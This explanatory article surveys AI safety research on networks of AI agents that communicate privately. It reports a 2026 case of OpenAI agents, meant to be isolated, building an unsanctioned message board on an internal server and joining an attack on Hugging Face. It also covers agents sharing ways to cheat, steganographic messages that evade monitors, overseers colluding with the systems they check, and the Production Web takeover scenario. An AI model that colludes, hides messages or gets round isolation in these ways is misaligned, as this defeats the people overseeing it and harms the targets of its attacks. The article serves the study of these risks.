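# Has AI safety research paid enough attention to networks of AI agents that communicate privately?

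## What the question asks

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most of this work has dealt with one AI system at a time, but developers increasingly run AI agents in large numbers. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with tools attached, that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. Agents that run side by side may be able to send one another messages that no human reads. Whether safety researchers have paid enough attention to this possibility became a pressing question in 2026. Early in the year, after the launch of an agent-only social network called Moltbook, the forum post *Controversy surrounding Moltbook obscures its very real, novel, unexpressed and rapidly emerging safety risks* asked whether anyone had "considered enough" the idea of private agent networks. In August, *Brief independent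 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that agents that build their own means of communication are a new source of risk.

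### The terms

A typical AI agent receives an instruction such as "find out why this program crashes", then opens files, runs tests and edits code until the crash stops. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to use "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but they concede that the boundary between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

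A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Two self-driving cars from different makers are one when they meet at a junction. If the agents can also pass messages or files to one another, directly or through a place they share, they form an agent network. A dozen coding agents with write access to the same folder are an agent network even if none has used it to communicate yet.

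Coordination is a neutral term for agents fitting their actions to one another, as when two coding agents settle which of them edits which file. Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents do not want. Pricing programs at two rival shops collude if both learn to keep prices high, even if neither shopkeeper intended it.

Writers differ on whether collusion has to be secret. Hammond and colleagues observe that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but for AI systems they use it more broadly to mean unwanted cooperation. Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) applies the term to agents that cooperate to gain an advantage on a task in a way their developers did not intend. Common usage doesn't seem to require secrecy either. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points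 out that people readily spoke of collusion among the OpenAI agents, although those agents were hardly trying to hide from humans.

The drawback of dropping secrecy from the definition is that it then depends entirely on what the responsible people want. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, lists separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem. This is harder when the agents have different owners. If two personal assistants swap tips on getting round a website's limits, one owner may approve while the other objects, and the website's operator will also have a view.

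A private channel is a way for agents to communicate that a particular party does not see or did not approve. Whether a channel is private therefore depends on which party is meant. For example, direct messages between two personal assistants may be private from their owners, who never open them, but visible to the company that runs the messaging service.

Finally, a single-model risk is one that researchers can find by studying one AI system by itself. A familiar example is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score on a task by means its designers did not intend. Hammond and colleagues' survey leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining multi-agent risks as hazards that come from interaction, some of which are absent when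 the agents operate alone.

A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues illustrates the difference. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, and trained one on US driving rules, where cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, where they move left. They then described the same road scenes to both models and asked each to choose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this extra training. Each model was following the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone could easily have missed the problem. Because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, the result shows how such a failure can happen but not how often it would happen on real roads.

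Many real cases involve both single-model and network risks. An agent that finds a way to cheat on its own test is a single-model risk, but if it posts the method where a hundred other agents can read it, the spread of that method is a network risk.

### Private from whom

"Private communication between agents" can refer to four situations, which differ in who could read the messages and who actually does.

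| Situation | Who could read the messages | Who usually does not | Did the developer allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents exchange messages that the developer logs | The developer | The public | Yes |
| Agents post on a public site | Anyone | Owners and developers who do not look | It depends on the agents' task |
| Agents exchange direct messages that their owners do not open | The messaging service, sometimes the model's developer | The owners and the public | Often nobody has decided |
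| Supposedly isolated agents write to a shared place | The developer, if it looks | The developer | No |

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and gives part of a task, an ordinary arrangement in business and research. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it intends its agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings, but that in some it turns on features that let a model delegate work to other agents, which can then talk to one another. The developer has a record of what they write, but recorded messages can still do harm. In a Google DeepMind experiment described in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026), 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures had an authorised message board, a shared knowledge base and direct messaging. Within an hour, some had found a way to cheat, which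 they shared through these permitted channels. Other agents used the same channels to warn their peers and audit the fraudulent proofs. The researchers concluded that developers should give agents monitored channels because agents without them would set up unmonitored ones.

Moltbook, which resembles the discussion site Reddit, is the best-known example of agents posting in public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* (2026), human observers noted troubling posts almost as soon as it opened. Other public pages attract no such audience. The investigators at Collusion Wiki found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and one of the sites these agents used was a small German wiki run by volunteers. Anyone could have opened those pages, but the agents' developer had blocked them from writing to the internet, so they were using a public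 channel without its permission.

The main worry in the forum post on Moltbook was direct messages that owners do not read. The evidence that agents themselves sought such privacy should be treated with caution, because Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* (2026) reported that several widely shared posts on the subject appear to have been promoting commercial services. Private messaging is technically possible regardless, since any tool that carries messages between two agents is enough. How private the messages are depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers processes the text of every message and could in principle inspect it. If the owner runs a downloaded model at home, no developer has that access.

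The OpenAI agents of 2026 belong in the last row of the table. They left their messages on a server that OpenAI itself ran to distribute software packages, and the company could have read them all. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. The channel was private from the developer because the people who needed to know about it were not looking there. Communication can therefore be private without secret codes, and in this case broader monitoring matters more than better decoding.

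### Whose attention counts

The AI safety field has no formal membership, but it includes safety teams at companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also includes university groups and non-profit organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrustworthy systems under control. A growing number of government institutes also belong to the field. One is the UK AI Security Institute, which houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a research review commissioned by the British government. Another is the Singapore AI Safety Institute, whose *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of that report's ten principles is "Multi-Agent Stability".

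The survey by Hammond and colleagues gives a fair picture of how these groups overlap. Its more than forty authors come from some thirty institutions, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the non-profit Apollo Research and the universities of Oxford, Harvard and Toronto. OpenAI is not among them. The authors state that their employers do not necessarily endorse the contents, so a name on the title page is stronger evidence that the individual knew of the risk than that their employer did.

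Several of the same people work in disciplines much older than AI safety, so the answer depends partly on whether work in those disciplines counts as AI safety research. Researchers on multi-agent systems had their own journal by 1998, when Nicholas Jennings, Katia Sycara and Michael Wooldridge published a roadmap of agent research in its first issue. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among agents, still cites that roadmap. Game theorists have analysed bargaining and cooperation between self-interested parties since the mid-twentieth century, and economists have long studied price-fixing. In computer security, "covert channel" is the standard term for a path that programs use to exchange information through a feature designed for something else. A message board inside a package server closely fits that description.

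If these disciplines count, people had been working on communication between artificial agents for decades before language models existed. If they are excluded, it is more plausible that multi-agent risks were "systematically underappreciated and understudied", as Hammond and colleagues judged in February 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because most of the older research concerned much simpler agents. Hammond and colleagues note that work on multi-agent systems had until recently concentrated on pure cooperation or pure competition, and that methods for teaching agents to reward one another's cooperation had not yet transferred to language-model agents. Including the older disciplines therefore greatly changes the answer to whether anybody had thought of the danger, but barely changes the answer to whether developers had guarded against it. A verdict on AI safety research is fairer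 if it excludes these disciplines and treats them as evidence of what safety researchers could have read.

### Three tests of adequate consideration

Paying "enough attention" to a risk requires three things, which don't always happen together. Somebody has to identify the risk in print, researchers have to study it in proportion to its importance, and those able to act on it have to do so, through the evaluations they run, the safeguards they install or the rules they write. Advice on risk management follows a similar path from idea to practice. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report recommends modelling threats, then evaluating systems for dangerous capabilities, and collecting reports of incidents.

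Whether someone has identified a risk depends on how specifically they must have described it. The Moltbook post conceded that researchers had already discussed collusion between AI systems, but its author considered one combination new: agents owned by ordinary consumers, private channels between them, and no single body responsible for the whole. A warning that groups of agents might misbehave is too broad to guide anyone, while nobody could expect a researcher to predict which server the agents would write to. It is reasonable to require a description of the mechanism, which in this case is agents finding a way to communicate without permission and using it to get round safeguards.

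It is harder to judge whether the attention has been proportionate, because that requires estimating how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it the existing work on single systems would prevent anyway. Hammond and colleagues attribute the lack of attention to the fact that multi-agent systems were rare and mostly tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses, and that the safety of even one advanced system remained unsolved. These explanations can also serve as a defence, since researchers with limited time arguably did well to start with the simpler problem and the systems already in use. The weakness of that defence is that they had little warning before large groups of agents appeared. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare in February 2025, but Wijk and colleagues report that a single set of OpenAI experiments launched tens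 of thousands of agents in July 2026. The claim of neglect also calls for some caution, because it came from a foundation that exists to promote research on this subject. Counts of papers, grants and tests offer a partial check on it.

The relevant evidence of action is what organisations did. A principle in a guidance document is a start, but it protects no one until a developer follows it.

Unsanctioned communication between agents shows that a risk can be identified without being adequately acted on. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues warned that colluding AI systems might bypass security checks and other safeguards, and they recommended testing groups of agents for this. By the following year OpenAI was using a suitable tool, software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious passages. The company ran it on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding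 agents, but not on the evaluations in which the agents built their message board and went on to attack Hugging Face. One internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in August after the investigation, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The admission that people missed the early signs is better supported than this estimate. According to the technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), some of those signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, uses "should have".

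## Writing about many AI systems before 2023

In the 2010s, most writers on AI safety considered a single machine and the people who had built it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems that shaped much of the later technical work. The paper describes an accident as a case in which a human designer had an objective in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a cleaning robot, the only robot in its office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean.

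Other agents appear in the paper as bystanders or helpers. Under the heading "Multi-Agent Approaches", Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system able to understand the agents around it, including humans, could avoid harming their interests. They also propose using one agent to check another. The reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour, could itself become an agent and search for situations that the system rates highly but a human would not. This checking agent would have to be the more powerful of the two, and they do not discuss what would happen if the two agents cooperated. In a footnote to a passage on delegation, they add that subagents may fail to serve the real goals of the agent above them, just as that agent may fail to serve human goals. They call this parallel intriguing but do not discuss it further.

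Amodei and colleagues come closest to describing an unplanned channel between machines in an example of reward hacking. An evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. They kept their scope narrow because they wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and thought that discussion of superintelligent machines often lacked precision.

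The book they cite for that discussion, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), had discussed groups of systems at greater length. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguishes collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together far outperform any existing cognitive system, from superintelligence that is faster than a human mind or better in quality. He also devotes a chapter to "multipolar" outcomes, in which no single power dominates after advanced AI arrives. There he worries mostly about economic effects, in which digital workers that anyone can copy cheaply drive wages down towards subsistence and competition may eliminate unprofitable things that people value. He also considers groups of copies that share one set of goals and so act almost as a single organism, and treaties by which many powers might merge into one. But his main argument about losing control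 concerns one system that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### The writers who started from many systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to arrive as many systems rather than a single dominant agent. He called these systems "comprehensive AI services". Each would be built for a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a component or training another model. Together they could do whatever a general superintelligence could, although none would need long-term goals of its own.

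This is only safe if the services do not combine against their users. Drexler argued that developers could prevent that by putting the same question to several systems that differ in design, share no history and cannot confer, because none of them could count on the others to back up a false answer. He developed the point in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), where powerful systems that nobody trusts propose plans, criticise them and check one another's work. Developers keep collusion fragile by varying what the systems know and the roles they play, and by limiting what they remember and how they communicate. The proposal depends heavily on developers successfully restricting communication, which OpenAI believed it had done in 2026 when it tried to isolate its agents from one another.

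David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Amodei and colleagues had applied the law to a single machine, using the example of a robot that is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies and so pours bleach down the drain. Manheim asked what happens when several systems pursue imperfect measures in the same environment. Their combined actions can push the environment into a state that none of them intended, or they can fail to coordinate when all would gain from it. A hostile system can do more damage by feeding a rival false inputs, exploiting the gap between the rival's measure and its owner's real aim, or taking over the rival's goal. Manheim argued that such failures were already occurring, largely unnoticed.

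The most ambitious work of this period was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and David Krueger. According to CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), the report aims to explain how 29 research directions bear on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. It also introduces "prepotence", a property weaker than superintelligence. Roughly, an AI system is prepotent if people could not stop or reverse its effects on the world once it was in use.

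Critch and Krueger sort problems by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems. One person instructing one system is "single/single", and many people relying on many systems is "multi/multi". They doubted that single/single delegation would last, because once one party can safely delegate to a powerful system, others will want a share in it or a system of their own. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* lists several background dangers from their report that do not depend on one faulty machine, among them careless development races and an economy in which humans have lost all bargaining power. It also includes the concern that solving some single/single problems could speed up the deployment of powerful systems.

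Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* at the end of the same year. They were concerned with situations in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off, as when each fishing crew takes a little too much from a shared sea. They proposed research on four abilities that help people and machines avoid this: understanding what others want and believe, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and reputation systems. They acknowledged that cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, as when firms fix prices.

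### Critch's neglect scores

Six months after ARCHES, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe and how neglected they were. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective", and those for 2030 are forecasts.

| Research area | Humans / AI systems | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
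|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | Zero / single | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making) | Zero / single | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero / multi | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single / single | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single / single | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single / single | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
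| Interpretability (explaining what a model computes) | Single / single | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi / single | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | Multi / single | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi / multi | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together through trial, error and reward. Critch did not rate it as especially neglected and expected it to be thriving by 2030. He gave it only 2 for helpfulness because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even research on getting agents to cooperate might, in his words, help them "collude at the exclusion of humans". He still recommended the field for its educational value, because he thought most existential risk over the coming decades would come from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour and from people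 underestimating it. Critch's falling neglect score does not contradict the complaint of neglect that Hammond and colleagues made in 2025, because a technique can be popular while its dangers go unstudied.

Critch's scheme also has a category for one human and many AI systems, which is the closest match to a company that runs thousands of its own agents. None of the ten areas falls into that category. ARCHES did cover it, so the gap is in the established fields he surveyed.

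The scores are weak evidence of anything beyond Critch's own priorities. One reader rescored the same areas from intuition and gave preference learning, which teaches machines what people want, an 8 for helpfulness, where Critch had given it a 1. Both placed multi-agent reinforcement learning near the bottom.

### A catastrophe with no single culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) used stories to show what a multi-agent catastrophe could look like, a question critics of ARCHES could fairly ask. In the main story, the "Production Web", new software learns to manage companies. Firms that adopt it outcompete those that do not, and within a few years machines have replaced most managers and workers. The automated firms trade largely with one another. Human banks are too slow for them, so they move to digital currencies, which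 leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods stay cheap, and nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives do not include human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep the companies' business, but the ending is the same. He calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments on the forum as tkgilbert, explains that roles in such a process, such as producer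 and consumer, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular agents do. Correcting or shutting down one AI system may therefore achieve little if the competitive pressure remains.

In a shorter story, two countries set their monitoring systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, and a malfunction in one system starts a war that kills everyone. More reliable sensors would help, but Critch also considers the policy of answering threats with threats a cause.

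The stories illustrate a mechanism but provide no evidence of how likely it is. One reader who admired the post objected that its firms and markets nearly always adopt the most efficient option, although large companies can survive for years without being efficient and customers can revolt. The same reader thought Drexler had already made the central point in a report that was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". Another thought the biggest problems did concern individual agents and that the post distracted from them.

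Critch also complained that he saw almost no overlap between technical researchers worried about existential risk and those who studied group-level processes. He welcomed the paper by Dafoe and colleagues as an exception, but noted that its co-author Joel Leibo worked at DeepMind outside the company's established safety team.

### Should the single system come first?

The main opposition came from people who worked on AI alignment, which Critch defines as getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy questioned Critch's argument in comments on the forum. The case for starting with a single AI system has four steps.

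1. A very capable AI system that pursues aims nobody wants is dangerous by itself.
2. Putting many such systems together does not make them safe. Any rules or bargains they reach will serve the aims they already have.
3. A system that does what its user wants will also help that user coordinate with other people, for example by negotiating, drafting agreements and warning of trouble ahead.
4. Work on the single system therefore removes the basic danger and also provides a tool for the problems that remain. Work on cooperation alone does neither, so researchers with limited time should begin with the single system.

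Kosoy applied the second step to the Production Web. In her reading, the management software fails in the ordinary way, by not serving its own users, and she did not see why this called for a new kind of alignment research. She suspected that people had no choice but to give aligned systems a substantial head start over unaligned ones. She also took the third step further than Christiano did, arguing that people could ask the first aligned systems to design better ways for AI systems to cooperate, and that those systems would have an incentive to adopt such designs if they thought others might too.

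Drexler's work directly challenges the second step. He accepts that nobody may be able to trust the individual systems, but argues that a group of them can still do safe and useful work if they cannot collude. If he is right, a group's safety depends partly on which systems can communicate with each other, and researchers could make progress on it before solving alignment.

Critch aimed most of his own objections at the third step. He regards alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls add up across a large society. If a million AI operations each have a 99.99994% chance of avoiding some disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is about 55%. At 99.99% each, it is practically zero. This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. A million copies of one model would tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance of no failure but makes any failure much larger.

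Christiano pressed him on the individual decisions, asking at what point a company would stop benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it was trying to benefit them. He said that an aligned chief executive would surely explain to the board where things were heading, and that if food and oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to supply the factories. The argument he was questioning also seemed to him to apply equally to humans trading with one another, yet they have not all lost sight of what they want. He thought preserving human values would take only a tiny share of resources, even over cosmological timescales. If competition did cause a disaster, he thought it would more likely be through war or insecure property rights, which was a reason to study treaties.

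In reply, Critch described a board that at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to proceed. Every other board is doing the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal. In this version, the system obeys its instructions throughout. Critch conceded that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that firms that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on.

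This answers Christiano's question about individual decisions better than the original stories did. It does less to show that cooperation needs separate technical research, because an assistant that was capable and honest enough might have helped the boards reach their deal. The two men disagreed about whether that help would come in time.

They also disagreed about how alignment research affects the pace of deployment. Critch thought that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so progress on reliability mostly brings the release date forward and leaves less time for treaties. Christiano expected companies to weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case better methods would make the released systems safer. Critch also argued that an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how rival companies' systems should bargain, because few large technology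 companies will pay for that research, whereas they already want their systems to do as they are told and will pay for research on it.

He also feared that alignment researchers who called multi-agent problems premature were repeating an earlier mistake. For years, researchers who made AI more capable had treated their work as a stepping stone to safe applications, and many came to think they had not looked far enough ahead.

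The two sides ended closer together than they began. Kosoy granted that systems loyal to different users might interact in ways that left all the users worse off, and that this needed more study. Christiano denied that he wanted to rely only on alignment. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, still guessed that an extra technical researcher would be more useful in alignment, but said Critch had persuaded him that the comparison was not very important. By then Critch was asking only that the field encourage both kinds of work. His impression was that almost everyone concerned with existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation, but he offered no count.

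### Communication out of human sight

The exchange between Critch and Christiano dealt with competition and bargaining between companies and their systems. Akbir's forum essay *Why multi-agent safety is important*, written with criticism from Robert Kirk, discusses hidden communication more fully. It uses DALL-E 2 and Imagen, two image generators from 2022, as examples of rival products. Akbir compares a newly deployed AI system to a child starting school. The parents can check each evening what the child has learned, but the other children teach the child slang.

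The slang stands for a finding from research on emergent communication. Agents that learn together develop their own ways of exchanging information, which rarely resemble human language and which people mostly cannot interpret. Akbir warned that even agents that normally write in plain language might develop new codes in "obscure components of regular channels". Ordinary interpretability methods would not easily detect these codes, because those methods start from a known decision, such as a model labelling a picture a hot dog. To investigate a hidden code, the developer must first notice that a channel is carrying more information than before. A statistical test might show that the messages had changed without revealing what they meant, and the developer would usually see only one side of the conversation.

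Akbir treats the spread of bad behaviour as a separate problem. An agent that is nearly aligned meets one that gets better results by cutting corners, and copies it. Its standards slip a little, which makes the next bad example easier to accept, and the other agent may then slip further too. This can happen without anyone retraining either system. Akbir does not describe agents that set up a forbidden channel to share such shortcuts.

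One of the 29 research directions in ARCHES, "interpretable machine language", concerns the need for people to understand what AI systems communicate to one another. Drexler thought that communication makes collusion possible and that developers should restrict it, but he was more confident than Akbir that they could.

One version of Critch's Production Web also involves concealment. Automated organisations run anonymous news sites and leak true information about companies to gain leverage over them. Readers can see everything published on the sites but do not know that machines run them. Deals between the automated firms are harder for outsiders to follow, mainly because they happen quickly and leave no records in ordinary currency.

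The remaining authors focused on other problems. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios is about competition, shared goals and treaties. Manheim came closer by discussing systems that deceive one another, but the failures he describes come more from conflict and poor coordination than from secret agreement. Dafoe and colleagues discussed communication at length, mainly as a skill that AI systems should have more of.

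## The lists of multi-agent risks drawn up in 2025

In February 2025, a report by Hammond and colleagues brought together dangers that earlier writers had mostly described separately. It describes three ways groups of agents fail and seven conditions that make failure more likely. Hammond and colleagues considered Manheim's paper the closest to their own, but thought imperfect measures could not explain every kind of failure. They found the catastrophe stories of Critch and his co-authors illuminating, but wanted more concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

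### How incentives separate the failures

The failure modes differ in what the agents are trying to achieve and in whether the people responsible want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and people want them to cooperate, but they fail to. The two driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle miscoordinated, since both had the goal of clearing the road. Agents can also miscoordinate when they have no time to confer, or when they learn together and cannot tell whose action produced a good result.

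In conflict, the agents' goals differ but partly overlap, and the agents fail to reach a deal that could benefit them all. Hammond and colleagues formally define conflict as any outcome in which one agent could do better without another doing worse. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. If many people had such an assistant, hardly anyone could get a table.

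Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete or to check one another. It also covers cases where agents share a goal their developers reject, which makes them "jointly misaligned" in Hammond and colleagues' term. Hammond and colleagues leave out agents whose goals are completely opposed, because one agent's gain is then always another's loss and there is no cooperation that could fail.

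Miscoordination, conflict and collusion need different remedies. Agents with the same goal can often avoid miscoordination by talking, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents improve. Conflict and collusion may become worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the aims that cause them. The same messaging tool could help two delivery robots avoid a crash or help two pricing agents keep prices high.

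### Seven risk factors

Most of the risk factors can contribute to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | One of the report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A used-car buyer cannot trust the seller's description, so even a good car may go unsold |
| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group | A model update accidentally disconnects a vast number of agents that depend on the model |
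| Selection pressures | Training, competition or users' choices favour harmful traits | Developers who select agents for outperforming one another may end up with spiteful ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another until events run out of control | Two pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises so rigid that nobody can stop them | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated |
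| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | A termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new methods of attack and new targets | An attacker splits a hacking task between a capable, cautious model and a weaker, less cautious one |

The factors overlap. Hammond and colleagues describe a conflict that starts because one side lacks information, escalates through a feedback loop, and continues because neither side can make a promise the other believes.

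### Collusion without a meeting

Pricing software at German petrol stations may have learned to collude without anyone arranging it. From 2017 many stations adopted programs that adjust prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Research cited by Hammond and colleagues found that the programs raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with more than one competitor. They consider this strong evidence of collusion.

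Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI. Two agents may coordinate because they have exchanged messages or because they have a common origin. For example, two copies of one model might each keep its price high because it predicts that the other will do the same. Monitoring messages would not detect this, since the copies would not need to send any. Drexler's advice to use systems of different designs addresses this problem better than cutting communication does.

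Agents that do communicate may use steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Two trading agents could treat a report that opens with "However" as a signal to sell. By 2025, experiments had shown language models passing hidden messages while overseen by an equally capable monitor. Agents might also compress their text or develop symbols that people cannot interpret. One possible defence is to paraphrase every message, which would destroy a code that depends on exact wording. Hammond and colleagues caution that watermarks, a closely related way of hiding a signal in text, have proved surprisingly resistant to paraphrasing.

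Hammond and colleagues' main safety concern is that many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and such a plan fails if the two cooperate. An overseer might, for example, report what a human would expect to see instead of what the other agent did. Drexler thought that developers could prevent such collusion, but they reply that researchers had hardly tested whether these oversight plans would survive it. They found even less research on preventing collusion than on detecting it, and most of the work on prevention dealt with narrow economic settings such as product placement on shopping sites.

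### Networks that change shape

Hammond and colleagues expect AI to enlarge existing networks, because software is easy to copy, and to make their members react faster. They also expect these networks to become denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many more people and services than a specialised program can.

Errors can build up as information passes through a network of agents. When Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite news articles, the share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. Instructions can degrade in the same way when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third.

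Harmful content can also spread quickly. If every compromised agent passes a malicious instruction to one new agent each minute, the number of compromised agents doubles every minute, and a single agent could reach more than a million others in 20 minutes. This calculation assumes that nobody intervenes and that every attempt succeeds, and it ignores how the network is laid out. *Institutional AI* notes that dense connections speed up both useful coordination and contagion, while sparse ones slow contagion but make it harder for the group to correct its mistakes.

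The connections in a network may change without anyone planning it. On one online forum, bots meant to enliven the discussion ended up talking to one another and sidelining the humans. Hammond and colleagues call this example harmless, but they are more concerned that agents may come to prefer dealing with other agents because they are cheaper, faster or more compatible, giving AI systems a more central role than anyone intended.

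Correlated failure is a further danger. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so vast numbers of seemingly different agents may rely on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect every agent that relies on it at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider variety of models and releasing updates gradually.

Hammond and colleagues also propose monitoring whole networks by measuring how much AI systems communicate, where clusters of agents form and which agents are most central. This could reveal a private agent network even if nobody could read its messages, as long as someone could see who was contacting whom. Such monitoring reduces the privacy of the people the agents serve. For example, two assistants arranging a medical appointment have good reason to keep their conversation from the public. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend research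 on cryptographic methods that would let monitors verify what agents do without exposing users' private information.

### When a group acts like an agent

Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven factors. Hammond and colleagues divide it into abilities and goals.

A group of AI systems may gain a dangerous ability by combining harmless ones. One system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together they could design and test dangerous chemicals, although none could do so alone. Testing each system separately would not reveal this ability.

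Goals are harder to identify. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each of which filters unwelcome content or tries to increase engagement. Together the bots might steadily shift users' political views, and the best way to predict their effects might be to treat that shift as the group's goal. Agents that depend on one another might similarly behave as if the group were trying to preserve itself.

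This way of speaking is useful only if it helps predict something that can't be predicted from the individual agents' instructions. Hammond and colleagues had no example of language-model agents forming such a collective, and this is the only risk factor they list without a dedicated case study. They add that methods for detecting emergence need a lot of computing power and may require information about deployed agents that outsiders cannot obtain.

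### Free-form messages and decentralised agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), published in May 2025, treats the subject as a security problem. It lists ten kinds of threat, including collusion, swarm attacks and attacks on overseers. Christian Schroeder de Witt, the Oxford researcher who led the group, had also contributed to the Hammond report. A revised version from April 2026 draws on research from that year.

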